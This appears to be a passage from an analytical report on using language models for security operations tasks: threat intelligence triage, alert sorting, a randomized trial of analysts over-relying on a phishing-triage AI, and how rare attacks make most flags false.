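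Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, as well as versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on the company's security data. All four were old models by the time the paper appeared in March 2026. These are the main results, with triage based on short descriptions of the articles:

| Measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o, fine-tuned | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
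| Relevant articles that the model accepted | 99% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Accepted articles that were relevant | 36% | 40% | 34% | 35% |
| Priority scores that matched the experts' | 57% | 55% | 60% | 59% |
| Useful new pages per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Precision on indicators | 82% | 85% | 88% | 69% |
| Precision on techniques | 28% | 35% | 24% | 18% |
| Recall on techniques | 23% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
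| Accuracy of attacker profiles (1–5) | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy of explanations (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The triage figures roughly fit a set with 99 relevant articles, of which GPT-4o accepted 98, along with 175 irrelevant ones. If the test included all 488 articles, GPT-4o discarded 214 irrelevant articles and one relevant one. Chen and colleagues warn that accepting so many irrelevant articles may add to analysts' workload. But a team that would otherwise read everything could skip 44% of the articles with little risk of missing a relevant one.

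When given full articles instead of descriptions, GPT-4o found all 99 relevant ones but also accepted 227 irrelevant ones. The extra text made it less selective, much as background material causes errors when models extract facts from long reports. The models also tended to give incidents a higher priority than the experts did, similar to how they overestimate the severity of vulnerabilities.

Fine-tuning reduced the models' success at finding new information. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models searched more selectively because they already had more knowledge of the incidents. However, a more selective search should have raised the share of processed pages that added anything useful, and this share fell from 57% for the original GPT-4o to 22% for the fine-tuned version.

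The technique task can be compared directly with AthenaBench, a knowledge test. GPT-4o named the right technique in 51.6% of AthenaBench's scenarios but found only 23% of the techniques in these articles, and most of those it named in the articles were wrong. An AthenaBench scenario describes a single technique, whereas an article may describe many, some only in passing. Analysts also have to judge which techniques are worth listing, so some of GPT-4o's answers marked wrong may be defensible.

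In one factual error, a model labelled a commit ID, which identifies a change to a program's source code, as the SHA-1 fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits, but an analyst who searched the company's computers for that file would find nothing. In another, a model described T1556.004 as "Bypass User Account Control", a way of getting around a Windows security prompt. The number stands for "Network Device Authentication", a technique for tampering with logins on network equipment. A reader who relied on the name would look for a different attack than a reader who looked up the number.

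Other answers were correct but not detailed enough to use. For WIRTE, a group that targets governments in the Middle East, a model wrote little more than that the group is linked to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang. The experts also expected the group's history, usual victims and methods.

A language model graded the profiles and explanations. After two rounds of adjustments to its instructions, it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. The profile scores of o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on any of the six criteria. Someone may have copied one set by mistake, so it is uncertain whether fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's profiles.

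Chen and colleagues built the Threat Research Agent, which compares indicators with outside sources such as VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files and addresses. Analysts then review the draft and give feedback. Such a check could catch errors like the commit ID in the example.

### Sorting alerts

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (2026), Rieger, Shah and colleagues at the University of Gloucestershire tested how well models can sort a security operations centre's alerts. They labelled 178 alerts by hand and gave them to eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Ai2. Each model had to classify each alert as real or false and rate its priority as low, medium, high or critical.

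Several language models caught most of the real alerts, but a linear support vector machine had the highest F1 score for separating real alerts from false ones. This is a simple, much older kind of program that learns from labelled examples, and it is far cheaper to run. However, someone has to label examples and retrain it when the alerts change, while a language model can start without examples. The test used only 178 alerts, so the result may differ in another organisation.

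The language models did worse at prioritizing alerts. Some found most of the serious alerts but also rated many minor ones as serious, which doesn't help an analyst decide where to start.

A model can also avoid mistakes by leaving too many cases undecided. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini was best at recognising malicious activity but classified every harmless case as uncertain. In a real security operations centre, a person would have to review every false alarm, so the model would save little work. The researchers prefer this to missing attacks. The test covered only one attack scenario and used an artificial alert.

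### What analysts do when a model is wrong

In October 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that when an AI had labelled attacks "safe", analysts missed three times as many as analysts who worked without AI. The article, Antipov (2026), *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), probably refers to a Microsoft trial with matching figures.

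Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft. The trial involved 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, randomly divided into three groups:

- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order and had no help from AI.
- 56 saw the emails that the AI had judged malicious first, together with its verdicts and explanations.
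- 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without any mention of AI.

Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, and their payment depended on accuracy and speed.

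The AI had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. For some malicious emails, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email. He also made some harmless emails appear malicious. Every analyst's set contained one mistake of each kind, plus four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. The second group received a warning that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

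These are the error rates for the group with verdicts and the group without AI:

| Type of email | Wrong with the AI's verdict | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that the AI recognised | 12% | 18% |
| Attack that the AI called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email that the AI recognised | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless email that the AI called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The claim of three times as many missed attacks probably comes from the second row. Each analyst saw one such email, so about 26 of the 56 analysts with verdicts missed it, compared with about 9 of the 52 without AI. The miss rate was 2.7 times as high with verdicts.

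But the analysts with AI did not miss three times as many attacks overall. With four recognised attacks and one overlooked attack per person, the average numbers of missed attacks were:

- with verdicts: 4 × 0.12 + 0.46 = 0.94
- without AI: 4 × 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.89

The two groups therefore missed almost the same number of attacks, but the AI changed which attacks people missed. Analysts with AI also wrongly flagged about 3.2 harmless emails each, less than half the 7.1 flagged by those without it.

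Analysts who agreed with the AI were not necessarily careless, because 19 of the 20 emails it labelled harmless were harmless, as they had been led to expect. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the errors, because in the second group the overlooked attack always came after the first five emails. The third group saw the emails in the same order but without the AI's verdicts. Comparing the two groups would therefore separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of these errors omits the third group.

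Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this because people mostly agree with those classifications and it saves most of the time. On the original emails, where the AI made no mistakes, analysts would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. With the artificial mistakes and 20% malicious emails, they would find 3.1 times as many.

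This policy saves time but misses attacks that analysts would catch. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, whereas automatic closing would let all of them through. At the error rates in the trial, it would reduce the share of attacks found from about 81% to 70%. Analysts without AI found 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of four percentage points compared with those analysts, which is not statistically significant. However, a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss that matters to a security team.

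### Other evidence on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Checking an email that an AI has labelled harmless also takes more effort than accepting the label with one click.

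Experts may be less prone to this bias in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies with strong effects used paid online workers, who had little stake in the task. The effects were much weaker, or absent, when experts did familiar work. Bono's results partly support this, since the AI's wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect on the analysts. But its wrong "not malicious" verdicts misled many of them, even though they were professionals and earned more for catching attacks.

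Another trial reported larger benefits. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC*, analysts who used a product from Dropzone AI finished investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The Alliance also reports that 94% of participants said their view of AI had become more positive. Dropzone AI, which sells the product, gives the number of participants as 148 and writes that users rated AI "94% more positively", which would describe the size of the change rather than the share of participants who reported one.

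In Bono's trial, people did better when the AI was right and worse when it wrongly cleared an attack. An average gain in accuracy can hide this pattern, so a buyer would need separate results for cases where the product was wrong.

### Why most flags can be false

Real attacks are rare among alerts, and this makes a model's flags less reliable than its error rates suggest. Suppose that a SOC receives 1,000 alerts and 10 of them are real attacks. A model catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990:

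- real attacks flagged: 9
- harmless alerts flagged: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 on average
- share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = 15.4%

About 85% of the alerts that the model flags as attacks are harmless, although it correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 95% of harmless alerts. Harmless alerts are so much more common than attacks that misclassifying 5% of them produces most of the flags.

Accuracy is misleading here. The model classifies about 95% of the 1,000 alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert would be correct on about 99%.

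The share of real attacks in a test therefore matters as much as the model. With the same model, 95% of flags would be real if half of the alerts were attacks, and 67% if 100 in 1,000 were. A team that tests a model on a balanced set of alerts and then uses it on its own alerts will see far more false flags than it expected. Reducing false flags also helps more than catching the last attack. In the original example, catching all 10 attacks would raise the share of flags that are real only to 17%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

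False findings take up experts' time outside SOCs too. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data transfer program curl, wrote in 2026 about an analysis of its code with Anthropic's Mythos model. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the findings were one new vulnerability, three false positives and one ordinary bug. curl's security team had to assess all five. That number is manageable, but hundreds of reports with the same proportion of vulnerabilities would be a heavy burden for a small team.

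### False flags and wrongly closed alerts

An analyst has to spend some time checking each false flag. If each check takes 15 minutes, the 58.5 flagged alerts in the example take about 15 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. This saves a lot of time even though most of the flags are false.

The other 941.5 alerts include one real attack. If the team closes them automatically, the intruder may remain in the network until something else reveals the attack. Checking all of them at $20 each costs $18,830. If analysts were certain to recognise the attack, checking would be worthwhile whenever a missed attack cost more than that.

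However, analysts may miss the attack. If they saw the model's "safe" verdict and caught only 54% of such attacks, as in Bono's trial, the break-even cost would rise to $18,830 ÷ 0.54, or about $34,900. If they didn't see the verdict and caught 83%, it would be about $22,700. A second check is therefore worth more when the analyst doesn't see the model's answer first. The percentages come from phishing emails with artificial mistakes, so other alerts could give different results.

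The comparison also depends on what the team does without a model. Antipov cites a survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells detection software, in which 1,450 security professionals reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and said that 63% went unaddressed. If a team ignored 63% of the 1,000 alerts in the example at random, it would miss about six of the ten attacks, while the model would miss one. Teams don't choose at random, but using a model that sometimes dismisses a real attack may still be better than leaving most alerts unaddressed.

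Wrongly closed alerts are also harder to measure than false flags. Analysts discover a false flag by investigating it, but nobody investigates a closed alert unless the team takes a sample. At a rate of one attack per 941.5 closed alerts, a team would have to check about 2,800 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one attack. A team that checked 50 and found nothing would have learned very little about how many attacks the model misses.

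The effort needed to check an answer varies just as much from task to task. An analyst can look up a technique number in ATT&CK in seconds or open the log record that a model has flagged. Checking a detection rule takes longer, but a program can run the rule on recorded attacks and on normal activity. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, a study with 18 Google analysts, examined summaries of past incidents. These are also fairly easy to check if the person who handled the incident reads them.

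A model's conclusion that there was no attack is much harder to check. An analyst would have to repeat the search, and even that may not be enough. As Antipov points out, if a network log never arrived, finding no suspicious connections doesn't show that there were none. The analyst would first have to find out which logs were missing.
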